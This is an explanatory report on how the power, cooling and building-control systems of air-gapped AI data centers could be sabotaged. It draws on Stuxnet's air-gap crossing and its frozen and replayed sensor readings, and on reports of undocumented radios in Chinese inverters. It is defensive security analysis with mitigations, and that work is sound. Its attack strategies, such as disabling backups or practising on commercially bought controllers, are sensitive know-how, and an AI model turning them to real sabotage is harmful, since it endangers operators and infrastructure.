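# Power, cooling and building management systems as sabotage routes into AI data centers

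## The power, cooling and control systems of an AI campus, and what an air gap covers

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of specialized processors for training and running AI models. Transformers and batteries supply the processors with electricity, and pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry away their heat. Small computers control this equipment. Outside manufacturers usually design and program the equipment and its computers, installers configure them, and service contractors return for years to maintain them.

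An operator who fears theft or sabotage can cut the campus off from outside networks, which security engineers call an air gap. The processors still need the campus's power and cooling equipment. Whether an adversary could use that equipment to stop, slow or damage an isolated campus depends on how the equipment works, who can change its programming, and which systems the air gap separates.

### From the grid to the chip

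Electricity enters the campus at thousands of volts and reaches the processor at about one. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in between, each of which lowers the voltage and raises the current. At the substation, a transformer typically steps the grid supply down to about 480 volts of alternating current. A conventional transformer does this passively, using windings around an iron core and no software, although large units often have electronic monitors and cooling controls.

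The next component is switchgear, cabinets of circuit breakers that route power around the site and disconnect a faulty section. A protective relay measures current and voltage and opens the breaker when they leave safe limits. Many relays are now small computers. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes them as devices that can report to a central server and still act on their own local programming. Some campuses also generate or store power on site. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) examines batteries that feed the load through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current.

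An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) uses batteries to carry the load between a grid failure and the start of the backup generators, which usually burn diesel. Its own controller charges the batteries and manages the switch from one source to the other. Operators have begun to use the UPS for more than backup. Song and colleagues describe commercial units that pass power in both directions, to support the grid and to smooth the sharp swings in demand that AI training produces. The National Academies' *Challenges in Federal Facility Control System Cyber Security* (2023), a white paper on the controls in government buildings, reports that Russian hackers targeted the UPS in a Ukrainian communications center in 2015 before they attacked the power grid, to block communications afterward.

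Power distribution units divide the UPS's output among the racks. Power supplies in each rack convert it to direct current, conventionally at 48 volts. Converters beside the processors lower this to about 12 volts, and regulators then lower it to about one volt. Embedded controllers run all these stages, and the ones nearest the chip must respond in less than a microsecond. No building network could control them at that speed, so their firmware and stored settings matter more than any live command.

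A one-megawatt rack would draw roughly 20,000 amperes at 48 volts but 1,250 at 800 volts, so designers are moving to 800-volt distribution. Some would also replace the passive transformer with a solid-state one, in which power electronics do the conversion and software can direct the flow of power. Song and colleagues count that control as an advantage, and it is one for the grid, but it also means that a programmable device replaces a passive one.

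### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a processor leaves it as heat. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, beyond which the necessary airflow becomes impractical. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts racks of AI processors at 50 to 100 kilowatts. Operators therefore pump liquid to the chips and keep air cooling for the rest of the equipment.

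A coolant distribution unit (CDU) circulates the liquid. It contains pumps, a heat exchanger and a controller that adjusts flow and temperature. The liquid picks up heat at the chip and passes it to a separate water circuit in the exchanger. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine with its own controller, cools that water. The heat then travels to a cooling tower, where fans and evaporating water release it into the outside air. Electronic drives set the speed of many of the pumps and fans. The National Academies paper notes that attackers have targeted both such drives and water pumps in other facilities.

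A server without a UPS stops as soon as it loses power, but it can keep running for a while after a chiller stops because the water and metal in the cooling loop still absorb heat. Engineers call the time before the equipment must shut down the ride-through time.

### The controllers and their languages

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as distinct from information technology (IT), which handles data. Its basic unit is the control loop, in which a sensor measures something, such as water temperature, a controller compares the reading with a target (the set point), and an actuator, such as a valve or a breaker, makes the correction. Operators watch the process and change set points from a screen.

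A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that runs such loops from a stored program. The building management system (BMS) sits above the individual controllers, collects their readings, raises alarms, and sends set points to the cooling, ventilation and electrical equipment. NIST calls a BMS a building automation system and includes fire, door access and physical security among its possible duties. A BMS can therefore affect a chiller, but the program that protects the chiller's compressor is usually in the chiller's own controller.

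These devices communicate through protocols that often give the receiver no way to check who sent a message. Modbus, an old and simple industrial protocol, lets one device read and write values in another. BACnet is a standard for building equipment. According to a separate NIST report on its security, a committee of vendors, users, academics and officials developed it around the communication needs of building automation. Early OT ran on isolated networks with specialized hardware, so designers could assume that anyone able to send a command was authorized to do so. Controllers also had little memory or computing power to spare for security, and many control loops could not tolerate delay.

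The lack of protection persists. In February 2026 guidance quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA said that intruders on such networks "can impersonate a device or modify a message in transit". Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades, according to CISA, which interviewed equipment owners to learn why they had not adopted them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* highlights cost and the fear of outages among the reasons. Some owners instead put a protective gateway in front of old equipment, which secures traffic between gateways but not between a gateway and the device behind it.

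*BACnet as a secure standard in building automation*, by the controls manufacturer Beckhoff, says BACnet offered encryption from the start, though hardly anyone used it, and that a modern secure version appeared in 2019. Teaching notes from LMU (2026) still describe adoption of that version as limited. Modbus has a secured form for ordinary computer networks, but the IETF draft *Security Protocol for Modbus Serial Link* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, finds no standard protection for the version that runs over serial wiring. An intruder who reaches the control network inside an isolated site may therefore need no password to send commands.

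### Why the plant and the processors share data

In principle, the plant could run without any information about the computing. Cao and colleagues report that most industrial data centers do run reactively, with monitoring software layered over simple feedback controllers that hold the temperature near a set point. AI workloads strain that arrangement because thousands of processors can start the same calculation together and raise their power draw almost at once, while the cooling loop responds far more slowly. Song and colleagues warn that this lag can limit computing performance, especially where job-scheduling software runs independently of the cooling controls.

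The obvious remedy is to connect the facility's controls to its computing systems. The system that Cao and colleagues propose uses the list of computing jobs to calculate the power each server will draw, predicts temperatures across the hall, and chooses cooling settings accordingly. Their temperature model had a median error of 0.18 °C in a test on a large working data center. Data can also flow from the power systems to the computing systems. Song's team cites a trial on a 130-kilowatt cluster in which software delayed or moved jobs when the grid was under strain, while maintaining service for priority work. Such a scheme also needs a signal from the grid operator, which is outside the campus.

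An isolated campus has to decide whether to put its facility controls on the same isolated network as its processors. Doing so brings every vendor's firmware onto that network. Keeping the controls on a separate network means that temperature and workload data must cross a boundary. One option is what NIST calls a unidirectional gateway, or data diode, whose hardware passes data in only one direction. A diode that lets workload data out to the cooling system would block commands from coming back into the cluster, but it would not protect the cooling system, which the cluster needs to run.

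### What an air gap cuts

The official US definition of an air gap is narrower than everyday use of the term. The *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary*, issued by CNSS, the committee that sets rules for US national security systems, defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under human control. Because the definition concerns a pair of systems, a computing cluster can have a genuine air gap while the BMS that controls its cooling is on another network with an internet connection. An attacker could turn off the chillers from that network without crossing the gap.

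A second weakness of the wording is that it mentions only physical connection, not wireless links. When a standards group for website certificates debated the term in 2022, one participant suggested adding "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, answered that he expected anything called air-gapped to offer a separation that nobody could overcome without physical manipulation. For a campus, it is more useful to define an air gap broadly, as the absence of any network connection to the outside, wired or wireless.

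Even on that reading, the air gap stops only network traffic. Electricity, water, fuel, spare parts, technicians and software updates on portable media still enter the site.

### How a compromised device could act inside

Equipment may arrive compromised or be compromised later. An implant is hardware or code hidden in a device, before or after delivery, for use against its owner. A later compromise starts with an unintended flaw, which an attacker finds and exploits once the product is in service. January 2025 guidance published through IC3, the FBI's internet crime center, lists weak authentication, default passwords and limited logging among the common weaknesses of OT products. Inspection before installation might catch an implant but is less useful against a flaw that nobody has discovered yet.

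Either kind of compromise needs some way to take effect at an isolated site. The simplest is a trigger set in advance, such as a date or an operating condition, because it requires no communication. But this gives the attacker less control. He has to choose the moment long beforehand and cannot cancel if circumstances change, and the owner may replace or reconfigure the equipment in the meantime.

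A device with its own radio restores that control, because it could receive a command over a cellular network or from a nearby transmitter. The site's network monitors would not record the command, since it never passes through the network. The signal still has to reach the device through walls and metal cabinets, and a radio survey might detect the device's reply.

Service visits and updates bring code across the air gap with the owner's permission. NIST observes that OT sometimes depends on a single vendor for support, that the equipment commonly stays in use for 10 to 15 years, and that maintenance staff may work unobserved in places such as electrical rooms and ceiling spaces. A contractor's laptop can therefore be as important a route for attack as an internet connection. Checking that an update comes from the manufacturer helps only if the manufacturer's systems have not been compromised.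 In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted code into a network management product before its maker distributed the update, and the National Academies paper argues that the same method could work against almost any building control system.

The last possibility is a forgotten cross-connection, which would mean that a network shown as air-gapped on the drawings is actually connected to another network. The National Academies paper describes facility networks as subnets within subnets, divided among departments, sometimes with several management platforms that each allow remote access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance treats a complete equipment inventory as a precondition for a defensible network. For an isolated campus, that inventory has to include equipment that installers left behind, such as a modem in the chiller room.

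### Stopping, slowing and damaging

Sabotage of the plant can stop the computers, slow them or damage equipment. An attacker can stop the computers by cutting their power or cooling, and they can restart once someone restores it. He can slow them, for example, by letting the coolant run warm so that the processors reduce their speed to avoid overheating. Slowing is probably the hardest to recognize, because a sabotaged chiller looks much like a badly tuned one. Damage lasts longest, because recovery depends on repairs and replacements. This is particularly true of large transformers, whose delivery times roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures that Song and colleagues cite.

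An attacker who succeeds in stopping a pump has not necessarily damaged anything. The National Academies paper mentions a hacker shutting down a data center's cooling and destroying many computers, but it gives no details, and modern processors normally throttle or switch off before they reach a destructive temperature. The plant has comparable protections. NIST lists pressure relief valves, electromechanical relays and other devices that work without software and cannot be overridden by a false command. Electrical trips disconnect equipment when current or voltage goes out of range, though a trip inside a digital relay is a program that someone could alter.

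Most of these protections prevent damage by shutting something down. This works well for a transformer or a compressor, but it does little to protect a training run, because an attacker who only wants to stop the run may just need to trigger a shutdown.

Staff can use local manual controls to restore operation, opening valves or closing breakers by hand. If the digital readings are false, an analog thermometer or pressure gauge will show the true state of the cooling loop. NIST cautions that manual operation takes people and time. A rack may overheat before enough staff can respond.

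Data centers guard against breakdowns mainly through redundancy, keeping spare chillers, pumps and UPS units that take over when one fails. This works because random faults seldom strike every unit together. But an attacker can make them all fail at once if the spares run the same firmware from the same manufacturer, and NIST warns in its discussion of industrial control networks that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. A spare chiller of a different make, with a controller that the first supplier has never serviced, gives more protection than an identical one, but it requires a second set of parts and a second contractor with access to the site.

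## Stuxnet, the sabotage of an isolated plant through its controllers

Stuxnet is malicious software that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran, in the late 2000s. It is the best-documented case of an attacker crossing an air gap and sabotaging machinery through its own controllers. The United States and Israel developed it under the code name Olympic Games, according to participants who spoke to the *New York Times* for a 2012 article (reprinted in D'Ascanio 2015, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*). When the article appeared, the US government had never admitted to using cyberweapons. Security companies and independent analysts obtained several versions of the code, so they know in detail what its makers intended, but its actual effect on the plant is less certain.

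Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, which separates lighter atoms from heavier ones. Natanz used the IR-1, which is based on a European design from around 1970. Langner, a control-system security specialist who helped decode Stuxnet in 2010, calls the IR-1 obsolete in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). He says Iran never managed to run it reliably and compensated by building centrifuges faster than they broke.

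Engineers connected the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, and added a protection system that kept each cascade running when individual centrifuges failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the shared pipes so that staff could replace it. Too many cutoffs in one part of a cascade raised the gas pressure on the remaining machines, and an exhaust valve then opened to relieve it. Siemens PLCs controlled these valves, and other Siemens PLCs set rotor speed through frequency converters, electronic drives that control motors.

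### How the code crossed the air gap

The controllers had no internet connection, but engineers programmed them from Windows computers, often laptops. The earliest known version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it spread only through project files for Siemens's programming software. Opening an infected file infected the engineer's computer, and the code could then reach any suitable controller programmed from it. Langner thinks the attackers either installed this version directly on a portable computer or passed it along on a USB stick.

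Versions from 2009 and 2010 spread by themselves through local networks and removable drives. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, the main analysis by the security company Symantec, reports that Stuxnet used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed and two stolen digital certificates that made the code look like legitimate software. Langner infers from the change to self-spreading code that the attackers had lost direct access to the people who serviced the plant, or that firms beyond their reach had installed the rotor drives.

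Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. It could only speculate about how Stuxnet finally got into the plant, and suggested a contractor or an insider. Langner says more definitely that it came in through contractors, who had weaker security than Natanz and carried their laptops and USB sticks past the guards and connected them to the plant's most important systems. The contractors need not have known they were carrying Stuxnet.

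The code also spread beyond the plant, and by September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 percent of them in Iran. Officials told the *New York Times* that a programming error had let Stuxnet spread from the plant to an engineer's laptop and from there to the internet. Langner rejects this explanation because an infected controller held only the sabotage code, not the part that spread. He argues that contractors took infected laptops to their other clients.

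### How the code recognized Natanz

An attack on the wrong factory would have exposed the operation, so the code checked where it was. The 2007 version read the labels that engineers had given valves and sensors. McDonald and colleagues found that the code compared these labels with the module and cascade numbers used at Natanz and with the number of centrifuges in each stage. It then waited for steady operation, which could take about 30 days.

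Later versions of Stuxnet looked for a particular Siemens controller and at least 33 frequency converters of two makes, one Finnish and one Iranian. They monitored motor speeds for about two weeks before the first attack. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) could not confirm that Natanz used either make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors, who visited regularly, did not know either. If the plant did use these converters, the attackers knew more about its equipment than the inspectors did.

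The code had to do all this without instructions from outside. The attackers could send updates to infected computers that had internet access, and once a USB stick carried a copy into an isolated network, the updates could spread from machine to machine there. But the attackers could not stop an attack after the code had reached a controller. Langner notes that only the plant's own engineers could have done that, by reloading the controllers from clean computers.

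### False readings and frozen readings

The 2007 version attacked the protection system. It closed valves so that gas kept entering a cascade but could not leave, and pressure on the rotors rose. The exhaust valves should then have opened, but Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the code had recalibrated the pressure sensors so that their controllers treated any pressure as normal.

The PLC's genuine program kept running during the attack but received false inputs. Stuxnet had recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings beforehand and replayed them in a loop. Control room screens therefore showed normal operation, and alarm software that relied on the same readings detected nothing abnormal.

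The later version attacked rotor speed instead. It sent commands to raise the speed by about a third for fifteen minutes and, roughly a month later, to slow the rotors almost to a stop and then bring them back up. Rotors vibrate and can break whenever they pass through certain speeds. Albright and colleagues doubt that the machines reached the commanded extremes in the time allowed, though they might have broken anyway.

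The speed attack suspended the PLC's normal program, which also updated the speed values in the controller's memory. Any screen that read this memory would have kept showing the last values from before the attack. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so a frozen number looked correct. Many descriptions of the attack, including the one in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), state instead that the operators saw recorded data, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

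A frozen reading is much easier to produce than a convincing forgery, but it is only believable for a quantity that hardly changes. Coolant temperature in a data center rises and falls with the computing load, so an operator who looked at its recent history would notice a flat line. A replayed recording would be harder to spot, but it would also stop following the load.

Stuxnet also hid its changes to a controller's program. Symantec found that it intercepted communication between the engineer's computer and the controller and removed its own code from what the engineer saw. The concealment ran on the infected computer, so an engineer using a clean one would have seen the extra code.

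### Why the plant's staff did not notice

The attackers avoided obvious damage. Langner calculates that the valve attack could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller at once, but the code monitored the machines closely and seems to have stopped short of that. He concludes that the aim was to shorten the centrifuges' lives. The attack also affected only six of the 18 cascades in a module. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) argues that this could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

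Iranian engineers were used to breakages. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that as many as ten percent of the centrifuges could fail in a year without sabotage. One of the planners told the *New York Times* that the Iranians were expected to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". Langner estimated that hiding the attack took well over half of Stuxnet's development cost.

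Antivirus software did not catch the early version either. Someone submitted it to a public scanning service in 2007, but the industry did not identify it as malware until about six years later. Langner suggests that staff could have heard the speed attack if they had taken off their protective headsets in the hall, since a cascade of 164 rotors makes an audible sound as it slows down.

Stuxnet was eventually discovered because it spread. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported it in June 2010 after coming across the aggressive later version. Iranian officials said their own experts had caught the virus. The head of the atomic energy organization denied any damage, while President Ahmadinejad acknowledged problems with a limited number of centrifuges.

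### The damage and the disputed delay

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues derived it from the IAEA's quarterly reports, which imply that Iran removed and replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. That was a little over a tenth of the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the plant's peak in November 2009. At the end of January 2010, centrifuges in 11 of the 18 cascades in one module were disconnected. Warrick (2011) reported in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* that inspectors' cameras recorded workers hauling away crates of broken equipment in the same period.

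None of this proves that Stuxnet caused the losses. Albright and colleagues called it a reasonable explanation. They also considered a badly made batch of centrifuges, which could have produced similar losses, but found it hard to explain why such machines would have lasted as long as they did. The *New York Times* article places the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, after Stuxnet was discovered, but the inspection data support the earlier date.

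Estimates of the delay differ much more. David Sanger, who wrote the *New York Times* article, said in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that the official internal estimate was 18 months to two years. He added that some outside experts thought Iran had recovered fairly quickly. Langner puts the setback at two years.

Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, disputes that Stuxnet caused a significant delay. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), she finds the evidence of its impact circumstantial and inconclusive. She argues that the attack may have benefited Iran, because Iran became more careful about protecting its plants while other governments believed that its program had stalled. Production figures partly support her. Albright and colleagues found that output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, when the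 centrifuges were being replaced. The Cato Institute, a think tank, notes that Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

Output rose, so the attack did not halt the program, but the rise does not show how much faster the program would have grown without the attack. Albright and colleagues note that production stayed well below the plant's design level and that in 2010 Iran needed more uranium gas to make the same amount of product. Their institute's 2011 update, quoted by the Iran Times, adds that Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total, which would make each loss more serious. But Langner reports that in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 5,000 spares for about 4,000 operating centrifuges. A temporary slowdown fits this evidence better than a two-year delay, which depends on an unpublished official estimate and on Langner's own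 judgment.

### Knowledge and access at an AI campus

The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, a way to carry the code across the air gap, machines that broke easily, and operators whose readings came from the controllers the code had taken over. Some of these conditions would be easier to meet at an AI campus than at Natanz.

Learning enough about Natanz to sabotage it was difficult. According to the *New York Times*, the attackers first used code to map the plant's control systems. They then tested their weapon on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered in 2003, which had the same origin as those at Natanz. Langner argues that realistic tests also required uranium gas, because an empty centrifuge behaves differently. The corresponding equipment at an AI campus, by contrast, is sold commercially, so an attacker could buy the same model of chiller controller or UPS and practice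 on it, or hire someone who has serviced one.

In most industries, a few vendors supply similar control systems to every site, so an engineer who understands one plant can use most of that knowledge at the next. Langner expected this to make ordinary infrastructure an easier target than Natanz. Data center companies that repeat a building design at several campuses make that knowledge even easier to reuse.

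But a covert attack also needs details of the particular site, such as its set points and the order in which spare units start. The valve attack depended so closely on the layout of the cascades that later changes to the number of centrifuges and stages would have disabled it. Operators of AI campuses often add or replace equipment, and each change could disable an attack designed for the earlier setup. Lindsay, a political scientist who studied the case, concluded that the complexity of such weapons makes defense more feasible than people generally think. His argument is strongest for attacks that have to stay hidden, since someone who only wants to turn off the chillers needs to know much less.

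Of the conditions Stuxnet relied on, the carrier applies most directly to an AI campus, which also depends on visiting technicians. A technician with several customers could bring the same code to each of them. An operator can reduce the risk by allowing only its own programming computers and keeping them on site. It can also use a separate, clean computer to compare each controller's program with an approved copy, which would have exposed Stuxnet.

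### Where a compute hall differs from a centrifuge hall

Servers lack the physical weakness that Stuxnet exploited. After a later blackout at Natanz, Albright explained in Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that an abrupt loss of both main and backup power would have destroyed some centrifuges, because they have to slow down gradually. A server, by contrast, normally works again when the power returns, though the training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which it can resume.

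An attacker who controlled only the cooling could interrupt the computing but would have difficulty destroying the chips, because processors protect themselves from overheating.

The cooling plant is a closer match for the centrifuges. Chillers, pumps and fans have motors and bearings that bad control can wear out early, and Symantec notes that heating and ventilation systems also use frequency converters. But a campus has far fewer chillers than Natanz had centrifuges, and chillers are far more reliable. The operator would probably investigate if several failed within a few months, whereas broken centrifuges were routine at Natanz. Spare units would also keep the computers running, unless the attacker had reached those too.

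Falsified readings are harder to sustain in a compute hall because the servers measure their own temperature and power draw with sensors that the BMS does not control. If the coolant arrived too warm while the BMS displayed a normal temperature, thousands of servers would measure the excess heat. The attacker would have to falsify the servers' data too, which means compromising a second set of products from different manufacturers.

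This protection depends on somebody comparing the BMS data with the server data. Facility staff usually watch the BMS while a different team watches the servers, and an isolated campus may keep the two sets of data on separate networks. Cooling software that takes its inputs from the servers can compare them automatically, but it should not be the only check, because an attacker who controls it could suppress the warning.

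The servers also cannot detect faults in idle equipment. If a UPS falsely reported healthy batteries, or a spare chiller falsely reported being ready to start, every server would keep working normally until the campus needed the backup. Staff can find such faults only by running the equipment under load and measuring the result with instruments that do not depend on its controller.

Slowing an AI cluster unnoticed would be difficult. A large training run divides each step among thousands of processors that wait for one another, so a few overheated ones can delay the rest. Engineers track the time per step and would see the slowdown quickly, but they might take a long time to find the cause. Faulty chips, network problems and software errors are common in large clusters, and engineers would investigate those before they suspected the chillers.

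An attacker could get into an AI campus through contractors, as Stuxnet's creators did at the enrichment plant, and would spend less on preparation because the equipment is sold commercially. The attacker could also falsify readings from backup systems, which can't be checked against the servers, but could not expect to wear out the processors in secret for years. It would be more practical to disable the backups before a power failure or to shut down the cooling openly.

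An open attack would avoid the cost of concealment, which Langner estimated was the largest part of Stuxnet's budget. He expected imitators to attack openly and to strike many similar sites at once. He also warned that more attacks could follow an open one, since protecting the remaining sites could take well over a year.

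## The undocumented radios reported in Chinese-made inverters

On May 14, 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found some Chinese-made inverters and batteries containing communication devices that the product documents did not list. AI campuses use both in their UPS units, and some also have larger battery plants. A radio inside the equipment would let an attacker call off an attack after the code had reached a controller, which Stuxnet's creators could not do.

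### The report and its sources

*Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* (McFarlane, 2025) relies on two people who stayed anonymous because they lacked permission to talk to reporters. Both said that US experts who take apart grid equipment to look for security problems had found rogue communication devices in some solar inverters. One of the two sources said that over the previous nine months experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

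Utilities usually put a firewall between their inverters and the internet to prevent direct communication with China. According to the article, which the homeland-defense magazine The Watch reprinted, the two sources feared that someone could use an unlisted radio to get around the firewall and switch inverters off or change their settings. Neither claimed that anyone had done so. They would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not determine how many products the experts had examined. Readers therefore could not tell how common such devices were.

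The US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries. A spokesperson for the Department of Energy told Reuters that manufacturers often failed to disclose what their products could do, and that "this functionality may not have malicious intent". The department was trying to close these gaps in disclosure with contract terms and software bills of materials, which list a program's components. A radio chip would appear instead in a hardware bill of materials, which lists physical parts.

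Two days after the article appeared, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called it "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources. A report from Denmark that month also concerned undocumented components in imported energy equipment, but in early June the trade group Green Power Denmark ruled out any link to the American reports and said the Danish investigation did not concern the solar sector.

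### Service functions, undocumented parts and implants

Public debate often conflates remote-service functions that the manufacturer documents, undocumented parts, and malicious implants.

Manufacturers normally connect inverters to their own servers to update and maintain them, and grid operators sometimes need to reduce a solar plant's output remotely. "All inverter companies, they do have something like a kill switch," Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council told DW for *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026). His group represents European manufacturers, who would gain from restrictions on Chinese ones, but his remark applies to his own members too. An owner who knows about the function can block it or limit who uses it.

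An undocumented part may have an innocent explanation. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, pointed out that manufacturers save money by using the same chip, often with a radio built in, across many products. The manual for one model may then leave out a radio that the manufacturer never switched on.

To show that a radio chip found on a circuit board is an implant, investigators need evidence of purpose, such as hidden code that turns on the radio and executes commands from outside. Even a radio installed without malicious intent can become dangerous if someone later alters the firmware that controls it.

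A manufacturer that wanted to shut down its inverters at an ordinary solar farm could often do so through the documented connection. A hidden radio would be most useful against an owner who had cut that connection, as the operator of an isolated campus does.

### The Energy Department's inspection

The Department of Energy investigated and shared its findings with some energy companies in a report dated January 20, 2026. It did not publish the report, but two news organizations saw it. According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices*, the department's national laboratories inspected about 30 inverters and found two whose communications differed from the official documentation. The department judged both differences non-malicious and unintentional.

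The department's main conclusion, as Nichola Groom of Reuters quoted it in February, was that there was "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality" in the inverters examined. The department still regarded any inverter that can communicate as a remote-access risk. It thought one compromised unit was unlikely to affect the whole grid, and that manipulating many sites together could do more harm but would be harder.

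The department also said the mismatches can arise because "as built" documents often list only the communication features that the manufacturer has activated, pv magazine reports, so it advised owners to check what their equipment can do and disable whatever they do not need. It noted that manufacturers may keep access for warranty or safety purposes, often under contract terms.

These findings make it less likely that malicious radios are widespread, but they do not refute the Reuters sources. The laboratories may have examined different products from those the sources described. Both accounts of the department's work also cover only inverters, so the claim about cellular radios in batteries remains unresolved.

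### What a sample of 30 can rule out

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all Chinese-made inverters in the United States contained a malicious radio. If the laboratories chose 30 units at random and their inspection never missed such a radio, the probability of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. This probability falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 9.5 percent. Thirty clean units would therefore rule out a rate above 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, but any lower rate would remain possible. The laboratories would need 299 clean units to lower this limit to 1 percent, and almost 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 percent.

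Both assumptions are doubtful. Outsiders do not know how the department chose the units, and a random sample would have been difficult to take because inverters are spread across thousands of sites with different owners. Units of the same model also share a design and usually firmware, so thirty inverters of five models might reveal a lot about those models but almost nothing about the rest of the market.

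An attacker could defeat random sampling by tampering only with equipment for a chosen customer. The national rate would then be close to zero, and even a sample of thousands would probably miss the affected units. The rate among its own equipment matters more to an AI campus. If a campus had 200 inverters and one contained an implant, a perfect inspection of 30 chosen at random would have a 15 percent chance of finding it.

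Inspectors can also miss malicious units, because a radio chip with a hidden function looks the same as one without it and the function may stay inactive throughout the test. If inspections caught only half of the malicious units, the upper limit on their share, based on 30 clean results, would double to 19 percent.

The two mismatches suggest that undocumented features are fairly common. Two in 30 is about 7 percent, and if the sample were random, the true rate could plausibly be between 1 and 22 percent. An unlisted radio would therefore be unsurprising at a campus with dozens of inverters, and finding one would not be enough to conclude that it was an implant.

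### The inverters that stopped working in 2024

The best-known case of a manufacturer allegedly disabling inverters remotely did not involve a hidden radio. In November 2024, some American owners found that their inverters had stopped working and displayed an error message. heise online's *Photovoltaics* identified the inverters as Deye and Sol-Ark units. Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, supplies hardware and software for the inverters that Sol-Ark sells in the United States.

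A commercial dispute seems to have caused the shutdown. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered affected owners discounted replacements. The shutdown apparently affected Deye inverters that had not been sold through Sol-Ark. EG4 Electronics (2024), another seller in the American market, said the messages on the screens referred to exclusivity agreements.

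Deye denied responsibility, telling heise online that only "a few inverters", all in the United States, had displayed a message and that it had not remotely controlled or affected them. This conflicts with BornCity's account of shutdowns in three countries. BornCity also reports that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which suggests that the connection was involved. An automatic check against a company server could have stopped the units without any employee sending a command.

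An isolated campus would have been safe from this kind of shutdown if its inverters had never been online. But some products may stop working when they cannot reach the manufacturer for a long time. An operator can test for this by running a new unit with every outside connection blocked before relying on it.

DW reported in May 2026 that there was no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

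### The American restrictions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates devices that emit radio signals in the United States, and manufacturers generally need its authorization before importing or selling them. It refuses to authorize new equipment on its Covered List, which names products that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. On July 28, 2026, the FCC added foreign-produced inverters to the list, regardless of the manufacturer's nationality. The agencies had warned that foreign firms could turn inverters off or use them to collect data, and that others could exploit them in a cyberattack.

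The agencies were also worried about dependence on imports. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Foreign Inverter Ban*, they noted that manufacturers headquartered in the United States accounted for only 7 percent of the country's inverter shipments in 2020.

The July definition was broad enough to include equipment that converted power in either direction, and it named "hybrid (battery-based) inverters", as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke shows in *FCC Modifies Covered List Entry for Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026). A UPS converts alternating current to direct current to charge its batteries and then converts it back, so this wording could have covered many foreign-made UPSs with a network connection.

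On August 20 the FCC narrowed the definition at the request of the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called. It now covers only inverters that can operate in parallel with the utility grid and sometimes deliver power to it, and that contain or can accept a component for remote communication. The FCC said remote communication includes wired connections such as Ethernet, and a manufacturer cannot avoid the listing by selling the communication module separately.

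The new definition does not mention UPS units. An ordinary UPS appears to fall outside it, because it supplies the equipment behind it and never sends power back to the utility. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls such units only "less likely" to be covered and recommends checking each device. The newer kind of UPS that Song and colleagues describe would probably be covered, because it can support the grid by passing power in both directions.

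Battery storage that exchanges power with the grid is mostly still covered because its inverter meets the definition, so Troutman Pepper Locke expects the August change to make little difference to large storage projects. But the listing applies to the inverter and not the batteries, so it would not necessarily stop the sale of a battery pack with an undocumented cellular radio, like the ones Reuters's source described. An inverter that cannot connect to the grid is also exempt, even if it supplies an entire campus.

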